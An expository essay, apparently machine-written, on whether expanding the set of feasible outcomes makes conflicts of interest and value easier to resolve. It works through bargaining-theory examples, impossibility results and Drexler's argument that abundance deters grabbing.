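# Does Expanding the Option Space Make Value Conflicts Easier to Resolve?

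## The question and the concepts it needs

The option space of a conflict is the set of outcomes the parties could bring about, together or alone. Economists call it the feasible set. It grows when a country gets richer, when someone invents a machine or a medicine, or when a negotiator thinks of a new deal. Researchers in bargaining theory, social psychology, development economics and, more recently, AI have each studied part of the question of whether such growth makes conflicts easier to resolve.

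Expanding the option space can help resolve a conflict, because the new options may include one that everyone prefers to the present state of affairs. For one person choosing alone, extra options generally do no harm, because that person can ignore any they dislike. With two parties, extra options can do harm, because neither party can ignore an option that the other takes, such as using a new weapon.

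The economist Fred Hirsch thought that each answer held at a different stage of growth. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs the argument from Hirsch's 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. While growth was supplying food, clothing and shelter, nearly everybody gained and quarrels over shares mattered less. Once people had those things, they began to want goods that growth cannot multiply, such as leadership jobs or a house surrounded by open country, and the quarrels mattered more again. Hirsch was writing about rich economies and a particular class of goods, but his argument is a reason to ask what kind of option is being added before asking whether more options help.

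### Two villages and a river

Two villages, one upstream and one downstream, share a river and could dig an irrigation channel together. Without the channel, each harvests 10 units of grain. With it, they harvest 40 in total and can split the grain as they like. On a graph with the upstream village's grain along the bottom and the downstream village's grain up the side, (10, 10) is the disagreement point, meaning what each party gets if they reach no agreement. The feasible outcomes fill the triangle under the line from (40, 0) to (0, 40).

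A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from (10, 10) to (15, 15) is a Pareto improvement, and so is moving from there to (20, 20). No further Pareto improvement is possible at (20, 20) because it is on the sloping line, where either village can gain only at the other's expense. The Pareto frontier is the set of all outcomes from which no Pareto improvement is possible.

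Only some points on the frontier are deals that both villages would sign. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any single party can bring about disagreement. Neither village will therefore accept less than 10, which leaves the part of the frontier from (10, 30) to (30, 10). Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union, where both sides prefer accession to a breakdown but want different tariffs. The villages likewise both want an agreement but disagree over which one.

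A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome, given a feasible set and a disagreement point. The next section compares several such rules. For now, this section uses an equal split of the gains, which gives each village its disagreement payoff plus half of what the agreement adds, or 20 each. The mathematician John Nash, who founded bargaining theory with *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), derived the same split for bargainers who can pay each other in money and who value each additional unit of it as much as the last.

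### Trading across issues

In the channel example, the villages have one thing to divide. Suppose they instead divide two goods, A and B, with 100 units of each. The upstream village values a unit of A at 2 points and a unit of B at 1, while the downstream village values A at 1 and B at 2. If they split both goods equally, each village gets 50 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 150 points. If the upstream village takes all of A and the downstream village takes all of B, each gets 100 × 2 = 200. The joint gain, the sum of what all parties get from an agreement, rises from 300 to 400 with no increase in the quantity of either good.

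This is logrolling, which Pruitt (1983), in *Achieving Integrative Agreements*, describes as conceding on low-priority issues in exchange for concessions on higher-priority ones. It works only because the villages have different priorities. If both had valued A at 2 and B at 1, every complete division would have totaled 300 points, and no exchange could have helped them both. According to the Program on Negotiation's *What is Logrolling?*, such differences are more often opportunities for trade than the obstacles negotiators tend to see.

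Nash's paper already contains an example of this. Bill and Jack can only barter. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash assigns each object a value for each man. In the solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. The trade raises the total value Bill places on his possessions from 12 to 24, and the total Jack places on his own from 6 to 11.

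Trade does not end the dispute, though. Starting from the even split at 150 each, the villages could settle on 200 each, on 225 for upstream and 150 for downstream (upstream takes all of A and a quarter of B), or on 150 for upstream and 225 for downstream. All of these deals are on the frontier, and the villages rank them in opposite orders. Negotiation in which the parties can raise the joint gain and must also divide it is called integrative negotiation.

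Without good B, the villages can only divide the 100 units of A. Each unit that moves to the upstream village gives it 2 points and takes 1 from the downstream village, so no division is a Pareto improvement on any other. The total ranges from 100 points if downstream gets everything to 200 if upstream does, but downstream has no reason to give up its share just to raise the total. Upstream would have to offer something else in exchange, which would bring back a second issue.

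### Three ways for the option space to grow

Putting B back gives the parties more to divide and something to trade. It helps to separate these two effects because later results apply to them differently.

Suppose the villages find another 100 units of A instead of the 100 units of B. Each can have more than before, but any unit one village takes is still unavailable to the other. More of the same resource ends the quarrel only if there is a limit to what each village wants.

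Now suppose that A and B had always existed and that separate committees settled them, each with an even split. Merging the committees lifts both villages from 150 to 200 without adding any resources. This is growth in the number of issues or possible deals. Most of the methods on Pruitt's list belong here. Besides logrolling, they include "nonspecific compensation", where one side gets its way and repays the other in some unrelated form, "cost cutting", where one side gets its way and the other loses less by giving way, and "bridging", where a new option meets the main interests behind both sides' demands. Only "expanding the pie", as Pruitt uses the phrase, involves adding resources, although people often apply it to all of these methods.

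The remaining kind of growth is in what a party can do alone. Nash's 1950 model excludes it by assuming that neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. On a river, an upstream village can harm a downstream one without its consent. Suppose the upstream village learns to build a dam that would cut the downstream harvest from 10 to 2. The channel would still yield 40 to share, so the agreements on offer have not changed. But the disagreement point has moved from (10, 10) to (10, 2), and an equal split of the gains now gives upstream 24 and downstream 16, which is 4 units less for downstream than before, even though nobody has built the dam.

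| What becomes possible | Total under agreement | Disagreement point (upstream, downstream) | Equal split of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 40 | 10, 10 | 20, 20 |
| A harmful dam, free to build | 40 | 10, 2 | 24, 16 |
| The same dam, costing upstream 3 | 40 | 7, 2 | 22.5, 17.5 |
| A free dam that also improves irrigation for both, if shared | 60 | 10, 2 | 34, 26 |
| A downstream well, of no use once the channel exists | 40 | 10, 16 | 17, 23 |

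If T is the total under agreement and d₁ and d₂ are upstream's and downstream's disagreement payoffs, upstream's share is (T + d₁ − d₂)/2. For a given total, this share depends only on the difference between the disagreement payoffs, so a threat that would lower upstream's payoff by 3 and downstream's by 8 still raises upstream's share. The dam that also improves irrigation both enlarges the set of agreements and shifts the disagreement point. By the formula, downstream comes out no worse only if the total rises from 40 to at least 48. A new power to act alone need not be a power to harm. The well, for example, makes downstream less dependent on a deal, and a well that yielded 30 would leave the villages nothing to negotiate about.

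Nash took up threats three years later, in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains that in this model each party chooses what it will do if talks fail, and the bargain that follows from those choices determines its payoff. Nash assumed that the parties could bind themselves to their threats. Without that assumption, the upstream village would have no selfish reason to spend 3 units on a useless dam if talks collapsed, and a downstream village that knew this could go on bargaining from (10, 10). Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, extend the reasoning to parties who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts, a setting in which enforcing threats is much less of a problem.

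One party can harm another without threatening it. If the upstream village builds a dam for its own fields without considering its neighbour, the neighbour still loses water. An externality is an effect of one party's action on others that the party does not have to take into account. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, explains that most externalities change what other people can consume or produce, as the dam does. Laffont (2018), in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, notes that people in markets respond only to the private effects of their actions, so the result is generally not on the Pareto frontier.

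Some externalities work through comparison. A good is positional if its value to its holder depends on having more of it than others do. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank (2005) reports that most people would choose a 3,000-square-foot house where their neighbours have 2,000 square feet over a 4,000-square-foot house where their neighbours have 6,000. But most would also choose four weeks of holiday where others have six over two weeks where others have one. Housing is therefore strongly positional, and holiday time much less so. Doubling the size of every house would not change anyone's rank.

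Writers use the term "positional good" in different ways, and one of the differences matters for conflict. On Tyssedal's reading of Hirsch, a positional good is a scarce good in fixed or nearly fixed supply, such as a stretch of seashore, whether or not anyone cares about rank. People who feel no envy can still bid against each other for the seashore, and making them all richer only raises the bids.

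### Interests, values and what "easier" means

The villages have so far disagreed about who gets how much. *Conflict of interest and value dissensus* calls this a conflict of interest and defines it as a difference in what two parties prefer when someone has to distribute a scarce resource. A value conflict is a dispute about what is right or what matters. The distinction is an old one in the field, and Aubert (1963), in *Competition and dissensus*, already treated the two as separate types with separate ways of resolving them. If the downstream village holds the river to be holy, then damming it is wrong whatever happens to the harvest, and an offer of five more units of grain may make matters worse. (A value that its holder refuses to trade for money or other material goods is a sacred value.)

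Real disputes often mix conflicts over resources with conflicts over values. People fight over land or water and argue in terms of justice or tradition, and *Conflict of interest and value dissensus* proposes that a conflict over resources grows more intense when the parties derive their positions from opposed values. Some experimental evidence supports distinguishing the two types. In *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, Harinck and Druckman (2017) had 127 pairs negotiate over either resources or values, and the pairs with a value conflict generally reached lower joint outcomes. Among pairs who had first done an exercise in affirming the other side, however, those with a value conflict reached higher joint outcomes than those with a resource conflict.

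"Easier to resolve" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an acceptable agreement exists, which requires a feasible outcome that is better for everyone than the disagreement point. If each village could get 160 points by taking the dispute over A and B to court, the even split at 150 would fail this test and the trade at 200 would pass.

Resolving a conflict can also mean that the parties find the agreement. Unlike Nash's bargainers, who know each other's preferences completely, real ones have to work them out, and the search gets longer as issues are added. Ten issues with five possible settlements each make nearly ten million packages. Adding an issue can therefore make a better deal possible but also harder to find.

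Another question is whether the parties accept the agreement as fair. In *Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts*, Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel (2022) found that, without a prior exercise in integrative thinking, negotiators who argued from values judged the negotiation less favourably than those who argued from utility, even when the objective outcome was the same.

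Finally, whether an agreement lasts can depend on whether it is enforceable. In a seminar on Nash's work, the game theorist John Harsanyi described cooperative games as those in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, and non-cooperative games as those in which they cannot commit themselves at all (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, 1994). A court would hold the villages to their treaty after the dam is invented, but without a court, the upstream village has a reason to reopen the treaty as soon as the dam becomes possible.

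No single kind of evidence covers all four meanings. Bargaining theory can prove who gains from a larger feasible set under stated assumptions, but not whether actual people meet those assumptions. In the laboratory, researchers can add an issue and hold the rest constant, but the stakes are usually small and the point values are often already assigned. Field data on windfalls, violence and life satisfaction involve real stakes, but wealth seldom arrives without other changes, so causes are hard to isolate. Histories of inventions that were supposed to settle moral disputes follow whole conflicts over decades, but they cover only a handful of cases, which were not chosen at random. AI agents can negotiate thousands of times at little cost, but it is uncertain how much of their behaviour carries over to people. They also matter in their own right, because people have begun to let AI systems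 trade for them and to use them for preference aggregation, which means turning many people's preferences into one collective choice.

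## Bargaining theory: who gains when more agreements become possible

The dam in the river example hurt the downstream village by moving the disagreement point. A party can also lose when the disagreement point stays fixed and the parties only discover new agreements. Each party can refuse any agreement, but this guarantees it only its disagreement payoff. Suppose the villages would have settled on 20 units of grain each, but a new option leads them to settle on 27 for the upstream village and 18 for the downstream village. The downstream village still signs because it would get only 10 without a deal, but it receives 2 units less than it would have without the new option.

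Growth can do this under some of the rules that bargaining theorists have proposed for how parties choose among agreements, but not under others.

### Four bargaining rules

Let x₁ and x₂ be the parties' payoffs from an agreement, with d₁ and d₂ again their disagreement payoffs. The Nash solution is the agreement with the largest product of gains, (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂).

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, offered an alternative that also depends on the best each party could hope for. Let a₁ be the most that party 1 could get from any agreement that leaves party 2 no worse off than disagreement, and define a₂ the same way for party 2. Kıbrıs calls these the aspiration payoffs. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the highest feasible point at which both parties get the same fraction of their greatest possible gain:

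(x₁ − d₁) / (a₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂) / (a₂ − d₂)

The egalitarian solution, which goes back to Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), is the highest feasible point at which both parties' gains are equal, so that x₁ − d₁ = x₂ − d₂. The utilitarian rule maximizes the sum x₁ + x₂. It does not depend on the disagreement point, so it can leave a party worse off than if it had walked away.

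Theorists usually defend a rule by listing properties that a good rule should have, called axioms, and proving that only that rule has them all. The Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies Nash's four axioms. Efficiency requires an outcome on the Pareto frontier. Symmetry requires equal payoffs whenever swapping the parties would leave the problem unchanged. Scale invariance requires that the agreement stay the same when one party's payoff numbers are multiplied by a positive constant or have a constant added to them. Contraction independence requires that the parties still choose the same agreement if other agreements become unavailable.

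Kıbrıs explains that one can read a bargaining rule as a prediction of what negotiators will do or as a recommendation an arbitrator might make. Nash meant his as a prediction. The difference matters because a rule that ensures no one ends up worse off when more agreements become possible is of little help to negotiators who have no reason to follow it.

### A shared server

Alice and Bob share a computer server with 12 units of memory (RAM) and 12 units of processing capacity (CPU). Each of Alice's tasks needs 1 unit of RAM and 2 of CPU, and each of Bob's needs 2 units of RAM and 1 of CPU. Each wants to complete as many of their own tasks as possible. If they cannot agree, neither may use the server, so the disagreement point is (0, 0).

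Suppose Alice completes a tasks and Bob completes b. Together they use a + 2b units of RAM and 2a + b units of CPU, with 12 units of each available. At (4, 4) they use up both resources. If Bob gave up a task, Alice would have spare RAM but only enough CPU for half a task more. Likewise, if Alice gave up a task, Bob would gain only half a task because RAM would limit him. All four rules select (4, 4).

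Now someone adds 12 units of CPU, free of charge. CPU is no longer scarce, so the only limit that matters is a + 2b ≤ 12. With the server to herself, Alice could complete 12 tasks, twice as many as before, while Bob could still complete only 6 if he had it to himself.

Each of Bob's tasks uses RAM that would support two of Alice's, so the utilitarian rule gives Alice everything and she completes 12. The Nash solution maximizes a × b. Substituting a = 12 − 2b gives 12b − 2b², which is largest at b = 3, so Alice completes 6 tasks and Bob 3, with a product of 18. (The old agreement of 4 each has a product of only 16.) The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution sets a/12 = b/6, so a = 2b, which again gives 6 and 3. The egalitarian solution sets a = b, so 3a = 12 and each completes 4 tasks, leaving the new CPU idle.

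| Rule | Alice, Bob with 12 RAM and 12 CPU | Alice, Bob with 12 RAM and 24 CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 4, 4 | 6, 3 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 4, 4 | 6, 3 |
| Utilitarian | 4, 4 | 12, 0 |
| Egalitarian | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

Bob loses under three of the four rules, so he would have good reason to oppose the upgrade. He would be indifferent only if he never needed more tasks than the new agreement gives him, a possibility that matters in arguments about abundance.

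Bob loses because the extra CPU means Alice forgoes more for each task he completes. Before the upgrade, she gained half a task for each one Bob gave up, and afterwards she gains two. A rule that responds to such trade-offs moves resources towards the person who can now do more with them. If RAM and CPU had both doubled, the trade-offs would have stayed the same and every rule in the table would have given each of them 8 tasks.

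### Requiring that nobody lose

Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to contraction independence, and a small example shows why someone might object. Let the disagreement point be (0, 0), and let the villages choose among (40, 0), (30, 30), (0, 40) and any mixture of these, such as a lottery between two of them. The problem is symmetric, and the Nash solution is (30, 30). Then an engineer finds a canal design that yields (40, 28). The product of the villages' gains is now 1,120, against 900 under the old agreement, so the Nash solution moves to (40, 28) and the downstream village's gain drops from 30 to 28.

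This is odd, because for any given payoff to the upstream village, the most the downstream village could get is at least as high as before, and sometimes higher. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, by contrast, both villages gain. Each still has an aspiration payoff of 40, so the solution gives them equal payoffs, which rise from 30 each to about 30.8 each. The new payoffs come from a mixture of (40, 28) and (0, 40).

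Kalai and Smorodinsky replace contraction independence with a weak form of monotonicity, which requires that a party not lose when the feasible set grows and the other party's aspiration payoff stays the same. Kıbrıs gives a short proof that only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies this axiom together with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. The extra CPU raised Alice's aspiration payoff from 6 to 12, so the axiom guarantees that Alice doesn't lose but gives Bob no such guarantee.

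Kalai's strong monotonicity drops the condition about aspirations. It requires that nobody lose when the feasible set grows in any way and the disagreement point stays fixed. Together with symmetry and a mild form of efficiency, this implies the egalitarian rule, as the upgraded server shows. The feasible outcomes include a square in which Alice and Bob each complete anywhere from 0 to 4 tasks. If the square were the whole feasible set, their positions would be identical, and a symmetric and efficient rule would have to give them 4 each. The actual feasible set is larger and contains the square, so by strong monotonicity neither may get less than 4. The only feasible outcome that gives both at least 4 is (4, 4), which is the egalitarian solution. The same construction works for other two-party problems, with the size of the square set by the egalitarian point.

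This argument depends on symmetry. A dictatorial rule, which gives Alice as much as possible and holds Bob to his disagreement payoff, is also strongly monotonic. Bob always receives the same payoff, so he cannot lose when more agreements become possible.

Even the egalitarian rule can be inefficient. Suppose Bob has only 3 tasks to run on the upgraded server. Equal gains would stop Alice at 3 as well, although she could complete 6 without reducing his total. The rule could be changed to let her continue after he finishes, for an outcome of (6, 3). But if Bob later finds more work, the feasible set grows and the revised rule returns to (4, 4), leaving Alice worse off even though more agreements are possible. The theorem therefore uses the weaker form of efficiency, which excludes an outcome only if some alternative would make both parties better off.

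### The need to compare people's gains

Equalizing gains makes sense only if Alice's and Bob's gains are measured in the same unit, such as tasks completed on a server. Suppose the administrator decides that Bob's tasks are twice as important and counts 2 points for each. The egalitarian rule now requires a = 2b, so on the original server Alice completes 4.8 tasks and Bob 2.4. Giving Bob's tasks more weight means he completes fewer of them, because he needs fewer to match Alice's points. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions stay at 4 tasks each, because doubling Bob's points doubles every product of their gains and doesn't change either person's gain as a fraction of their maximum.

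In *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Rachmilevitch (2012) describes a split at the core of bargaining theory over what payoff numbers mean. On one view, they only represent a person's own preferences, which fits the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. On the other, they measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay, as the egalitarian and utilitarian rules require. Symmetry, weak efficiency and strong monotonicity together lead to the egalitarian rule, which depends on the scale of the payoffs, so no rule can meet all three conditions and also be scale invariant.

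The rule of equalizing gains would protect both sides from losing out when more agreements become possible, but it is hardest to apply to value conflicts. An arbitrator dividing grain between two villages can at least weigh it. If one village wants a harvest and the other wants to keep a river holy, there is no obvious unit for comparing their gains.

One might suspect that the trouble comes from reducing every problem to payoffs in the first place. A plain fifty-fifty split of a resource, for instance, requires no payoff numbers. Chen and Maskin (1999), in *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*, let the rule depend directly on what the parties own and can produce. Two people divide a stock of inputs, and each then turns their share into output privately. The rule must be efficient, must treat people with identical production abilities identically, and must not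 harm either person when technology improves. Chen and Maskin proved that the egalitarian rule is again the only one that qualifies. The fifty-fifty split fails on efficiency, because when larger batches are more productive than small ones, the two may do better with a lottery in which one person gets most of the inputs. (If there is only one input and its returns never increase, the fifty-fifty split passes all three tests.)

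Chen and Maskin also suggest a way to apply the rule without judging which person is better off. They would score each person's best possible outcome, across every technology that could ever exist, as 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also measures each person against a personal maximum, but that maximum shifts whenever the feasible set does. Their maximum is fixed in advance, so growth cannot change the scale. The drawback is that someone has to say now what the best imaginable technology would give each person.

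Real negotiators might not follow the egalitarian rule. Alice would rather have the 6 tasks she gets under the Nash solution than the 4 she gets under the egalitarian one, and she has some theoretical reason to expect 6. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), as summarized by Kıbrıs, studied two bargainers who take turns making offers and found that the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the bargainers become more patient. In that model, ordinary bargaining leads to Bob's loss. Preventing it would take an arbitrator, or a rule that both accepted before they knew whose resource would grow.

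Such a rule would also remove a motive for sabotage. Chen and Maskin point out that people may need monotonicity for this reason if they can damage one another's means of production. Under the Nash solution, Bob gains a task if the new processors break, so he has a reason to break them.

### Growth and guaranteed shares

So far, disagreement has meant that nobody could use anything. People who own something in common often have a stronger claim, which is that no arrangement should leave them worse off than an equal share would. Moulin and Thomson (1988), in *Can everyone benefit from growth?*, proved that this modest guarantee cannot always coexist with efficiency and gains for all. No rule for dividing a stock of goods satisfies all of the following:

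- The division is efficient.
- When the stock grows, nobody loses.
- Everyone does at least as well as they would with an equal share of every good.

The server example again shows why. Half of the original machine is 6 RAM and 6 CPU, enough for 3 tasks by either user. With 12 more CPU, half of the machine is 6 RAM and 12 CPU, enough for 6 of Alice's tasks or 3 of Bob's. Completing 6 of Alice's tasks and 3 of Bob's uses all the RAM, so (6, 3) is the only outcome that meets both guarantees. Bob therefore avoids losing from the new CPU only if he had at most 3 tasks before it was added.

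If the original server gets 12 more RAM instead, the same reasoning shows that the outcome has to be (3, 6), so Alice must have had at most 3 tasks before. But on the original server both could complete 4, so a division that gave neither more than 3 was inefficient. So any rule that meets the guarantee and never wastes resources makes somebody lose from at least one of the two upgrades.

Weakening the guarantee does not remove the conflict. According to *Fair Allocation Rules* (Thomson 2011), the conflict remains even if each person is entitled only to what they could get from some fixed percentage of the stock, however small. It also remains if fairness requires only that nobody receive more of every good than somebody else. It disappears when people have no guaranteed share, which is how the egalitarian rule avoids it. Under that rule, upgrading the server does not leave Bob worse off,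 but Alice is limited to 4 tasks. She could complete 6 with half of the machine, so she would prefer to divide it equally.

How often the conflict arises depends on the goods. Moulin and Thomson's negative results rely on goods that people want in nearly fixed proportions, as Alice and Bob want RAM and CPU. Thomson reports a positive result for goods that people readily substitute for one another. If everyone starts with an equal share of every good and trades at market prices, nobody loses when the stock grows, provided that people always buy more of the other goods when one good's price rises and more of every good as they get richer. Extra CPU would not hurt Bob if he could run his tasks on CPU instead of RAM.

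### Growth over a long time

Some improvements hurt some people, but the losses might even out over time. The economist John Hicks argued in 1941 that if a society keeps becoming more efficient, almost everyone will probably be better off after long enough. Xu and Yoshihara (2025), in *Does dynamic market competition with technological innovation leave no one behind?*, turned this into an axiom and tested it.

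In Xu and Yoshihara's model, each generation is one person, who works when young and lives on savings when old. Technology improves from period to period and approaches a limit. Their axiom, Hicksian Optimism, requires only that the young and the old in the distant future be at least as well off as the young and the old were at the start. People may lose in the meantime. Xu and Yoshihara add a form of efficiency and an individual rationality condition, under which the young must get at least what they could produce working alone and the old at least what their own savings would give them. They prove that no rule for allocating resources satisfies all three. Competitive markets satisfy the last two, so they cannot guarantee Hicksian Optimism.

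Their proof resembles the argument about the two upgrades. Technology can develop in more than one direction from the same starting point, and the starting allocation has to be fixed before anyone knows which one it will take. An allocation that leaves room for everyone to gain along one path may leave none along another. Xu and Yoshihara acknowledge that a rule under which everyone gained would be easy to design if only one path were possible. So the theorem rules out a guarantee that everyone will gain in all economies of this kind. It does not show that every growing economy leaves somebody behind, although some of their wording suggests this.

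### Can the winners pay the losers?

The standard reply to results like these is that when the total grows, the winners can compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Economists call this the Kaldor-Hicks test.

The upgraded server does not pass if Alice can offer Bob only server time. Every feasible outcome that gives Bob at least 4 tasks gives Alice at most 4, so the upgrade creates no Pareto improvement on the old agreement. Suppose instead that they can also pay each other money and that a task is worth $1 to either of them. Alice could run 12 tasks and pay Bob $5, leaving her with $7. Both would be better off than with the $4 worth of tasks each had before. If they bargained over server time and money together, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions would all give them $6 each, so Bob would have good reason to vote for the upgrade. Money helps here for the same reason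 that a second issue helped the villages.

So the reply is sound in principle when the parties have a suitable means of payment and agree on the payment in the same deal as the growth. But the Kaldor-Hicks test requires only that compensation be possible. Xu and Yoshihara object that it includes no mechanism for making anyone pay, and without one the loser stays worse off. If Alice already controls the new processors, she has no selfish reason to send Bob $5 afterwards.

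Xu and Yoshihara agree that, because the economy in their model has grown, a government could redistribute enough to make everyone at least as well off as their predecessors. But some people might then end up with less than they could get on their own, which violates individual rationality and gives them a reason to withdraw. Compensation also requires a loss that money can make up for, so it may not work where a sacred value is at stake.

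### Counting the options

Each example so far started with an agreement and showed the effect of one particular expansion on it. Another approach is to suppose that people keep thinking of new options, then count how many everyone prefers to the present situation and how many are left to argue over.

In *The Number of Outcomes in the Pareto-Optimal Set of Discrete Bargaining Games*, O'Neill (1981) studied a model in which n parties must choose one of m options and every combination of rankings is equally likely, so one party's ranking gives no information about another's.

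Suppose the status quo is a median outcome for each party, so a random option has a one-in-two chance of being better for that party. If the preferences of n parties are independent, the chance that all of them prefer a random option is 1/2ⁿ, and the expected number of such options among m is m/2ⁿ. Doubling the number of options doubles this expected number, but each additional party halves it. To expect one option that everybody prefers to the status quo, 2 parties need 4 options, 10 parties need 1,024, and 20 parties need about a million.

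To count the efficient options for two parties, list all the options from party 1's favorite to its least favorite. An option is efficient if party 2 likes it better than everything above it on the list, because otherwise some option higher up is better for both. The first option always qualifies. The second has a 1/2 chance of being party 2's favorite of the first two, the third has a 1/3 chance of being its favorite of the first three, and so on. The expected number of efficient options is therefore

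1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m

which grows very slowly, roughly as the natural logarithm of m. For more parties, the same listing argument lets one build up the answer one party at a time. If E(m, n) is the expected number for m options and n parties, then E(m, n) is the sum of E(i, n − 1)/i for i from 1 to m.

Mathematicians have worked on this problem many times because it also arises in computing, where the task is to find the points in a data set that no other point beats on every measure. *Maxima in Hypercubes* (Bai, Devroye and colleagues, 2005) lists half a dozen separate rederivations, including O'Neill's and one by Bentley and colleagues. When m is very large, the number of such points is close to (log m)ⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!, but the approximation can be poor for ordinary values of m. For 10 parties and 1,000 options, it gives 99, while the exact sum gives 765.

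The table below also includes a measure of how good a compromise can get. Each option's score is its percentile, from 0 to 100, on the scale of the party that likes it least. The last column gives the average score of the highest-scoring option.

| Parties | Options | Expected number that all prefer to the status quo | Chance of at least one | Expected number of efficient options | Best compromise, percentile for the least satisfied party |
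|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2.5 | 94% | 2.9 | 73rd |
| 2 | 1,000 | 250 | nearly 100% | 7.5 | 97th |
| 3 | 10 | 1.25 | 74% | 5.1 | 59th |
| 3 | 1,000 | 125 | nearly 100% | 28.8 | 91st |
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 1% | 9.9 | 25th |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.98 | 62% | 765 | 52nd |

Two or three parties gain a lot when the number of options rises from 10 to 1,000. Many options are then better than the status quo for all of them, and the best compromise is close to what each party would have chosen alone. Ten parties gain much less. Even with 1,000 options, there is only a 62% chance that at least one is better than the status quo for all ten. About three-quarters of the options are efficient, so ruling out the inefficient ones still leaves most of the list. Majority voting may not settle the choice among those that remain, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

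These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the parties' tastes are independent. If the parties had the same tastes, half of the options would improve on the status quo for all of them and only one would be efficient. If two parties had exactly opposite tastes, no option would improve on the status quo for both and every option would be efficient. Disputes over a limited budget are closer to this second case. Bai and colleagues consider points spread evenly below a budget line, where the two parties' payoffs cannot add up to more than a fixed total. They find that the number of efficient points is about 1.77 times the square root of m, which is 56 for 1,000 options, compared with 7.5 under independence.

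Real options are not random draws either. A negotiator who knows what both sides care about will look for deals that suit both, and should find improvements faster than m/2ⁿ implies. An inventor who works for one side may look for options that favor that side, and so find improvements for both more slowly.

More options do not remove the disagreement, even in the favorable case of two parties with independent tastes. The parties rank any two efficient options in opposite orders, and the expected number of efficient options rises from 2.9 to 7.5. On average, about 6 of the 7.5 are better than the status quo for both parties, so most are serious candidates. With 1,000 options, the parties have more to gain from agreeing, because they can almost certainly find something that both like very much. But however many options there are, each party's favorite is still a random draw from the other's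 point of view, so on average it is only a median outcome for the other party. With 1,000 options, that is about half the scale worse than the other party's own favorite.

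## The argument that abundance reduces conflict

If every likely agreement would make two parties very well off, they can lose interest in fighting over which one to choose, even if they still disagree about which is best. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, made this argument in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and in a 2024 essay with the same title. He expects advanced AI to multiply what people can produce, perhaps a thousandfold, and thinks that rivals who understand this in advance will have much less reason to fight over shares. He uses "Paretotopian" to describe futures that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present.

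### From a fixed pie to a thousandfold increase

Drexler begins with two actors, A and B, who divide one unit of resources, so whatever A gains, B loses. Drexler then measures outcomes by their utility, meaning how much each actor values what it has. The utility is logarithmic, so every doubling is worth the same, and going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. A loss may then hurt one actor more than it helps the other, but their interests are still opposed.

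Next, the pie grows by 50%. If A and B started with half a unit each, both can now have 0.75. But if A takes 90% of the new total, A gets 1.35 and B gets 0.15, less than a third of what B had before. Drexler accepts that incentives for greed are still strong at this point. Even this much growth takes about 12 years at 3.5% a year, which he gives as the usual growth rate of the world economy.

If the pie grows to 1,000 units, an equal split gives each party 500, while a 90% grab gives A 900 and B 100. Even B then has 200 times its original holding. Drexler argues that to someone who now has half a unit, 500 and 900 both look enormous and the difference between them looks small. Trying to take 900 could also start a fight in which A loses the 500. As he put it in the talk, "Greed brings risk", so each party does best to aim for a division that the others will find reasonably fair.

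### How much risk should deter a grab

A simple model shows how much risk is enough. Two parties hold half a unit each, and the pie can grow from 1 to K. If they share, each gets K/2. If one of them grabs, it gets 0.9K, except that with probability p the growth fails and both keep their old half-units. Writing u for utility, grabbing pays if

(1 − p) × u(0.9K) + p × u(0.5) > u(0.5K)

This holds whenever p is below the break-even risk

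p* = [u(0.9K) − u(0.5K)] / [u(0.9K) − u(0.5)]

With logarithmic utility, p* simplifies to ln 1.8 / ln(1.8K). The table compares this with linear utility, where each extra unit is worth as much as the last, and with −1/q, where q is the party's holding and utility approaches a ceiling as q grows.

| Size of the pie after growth (K) | Break-even risk, linear utility | Break-even risk, logarithmic utility | Break-even risk, utility −1/q |
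|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 71% | 59% | 47% |
| 10 | 47% | 20% | 5% |
| 100 | 45% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 8% | 0.04% |

With logarithmic utility and 50% growth, a party should grab even if the attempt is somewhat more likely to fail than to succeed. With thousandfold growth, a 10% risk of failure is enough to deter it. Drexler's conclusion therefore holds in this model, but his explanation needs correcting. Moving from 50% to 90% of the pie adds ln 1.8, or about 0.59, to a party's utility however large the pie is, but the loss from failure grows with the pie. Falling back from an equal share to the old half-unit lowers utility by ln K, which is 0.41 when K is 1.5 and 6.9 when K is 1,000.

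Drexler recognizes the difficulty in a footnote. He points out that most people who receive $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling that income than about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million, yet the two differences are equal under logarithmic utility. He concludes that the utility of an outcome should depend on the situation from which a person views it.

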